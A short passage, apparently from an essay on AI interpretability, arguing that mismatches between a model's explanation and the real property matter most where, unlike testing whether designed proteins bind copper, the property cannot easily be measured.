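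Unlike the people watching the cameras, biologists can often measure the disputed property directly. The company could test whether its designed proteins bind copper, and would soon find that the label was wrong. Concept mismatch is most dangerous where such a measurement is slow, expensive or impossible, which is also where people would most like to rely on the model's explanation.
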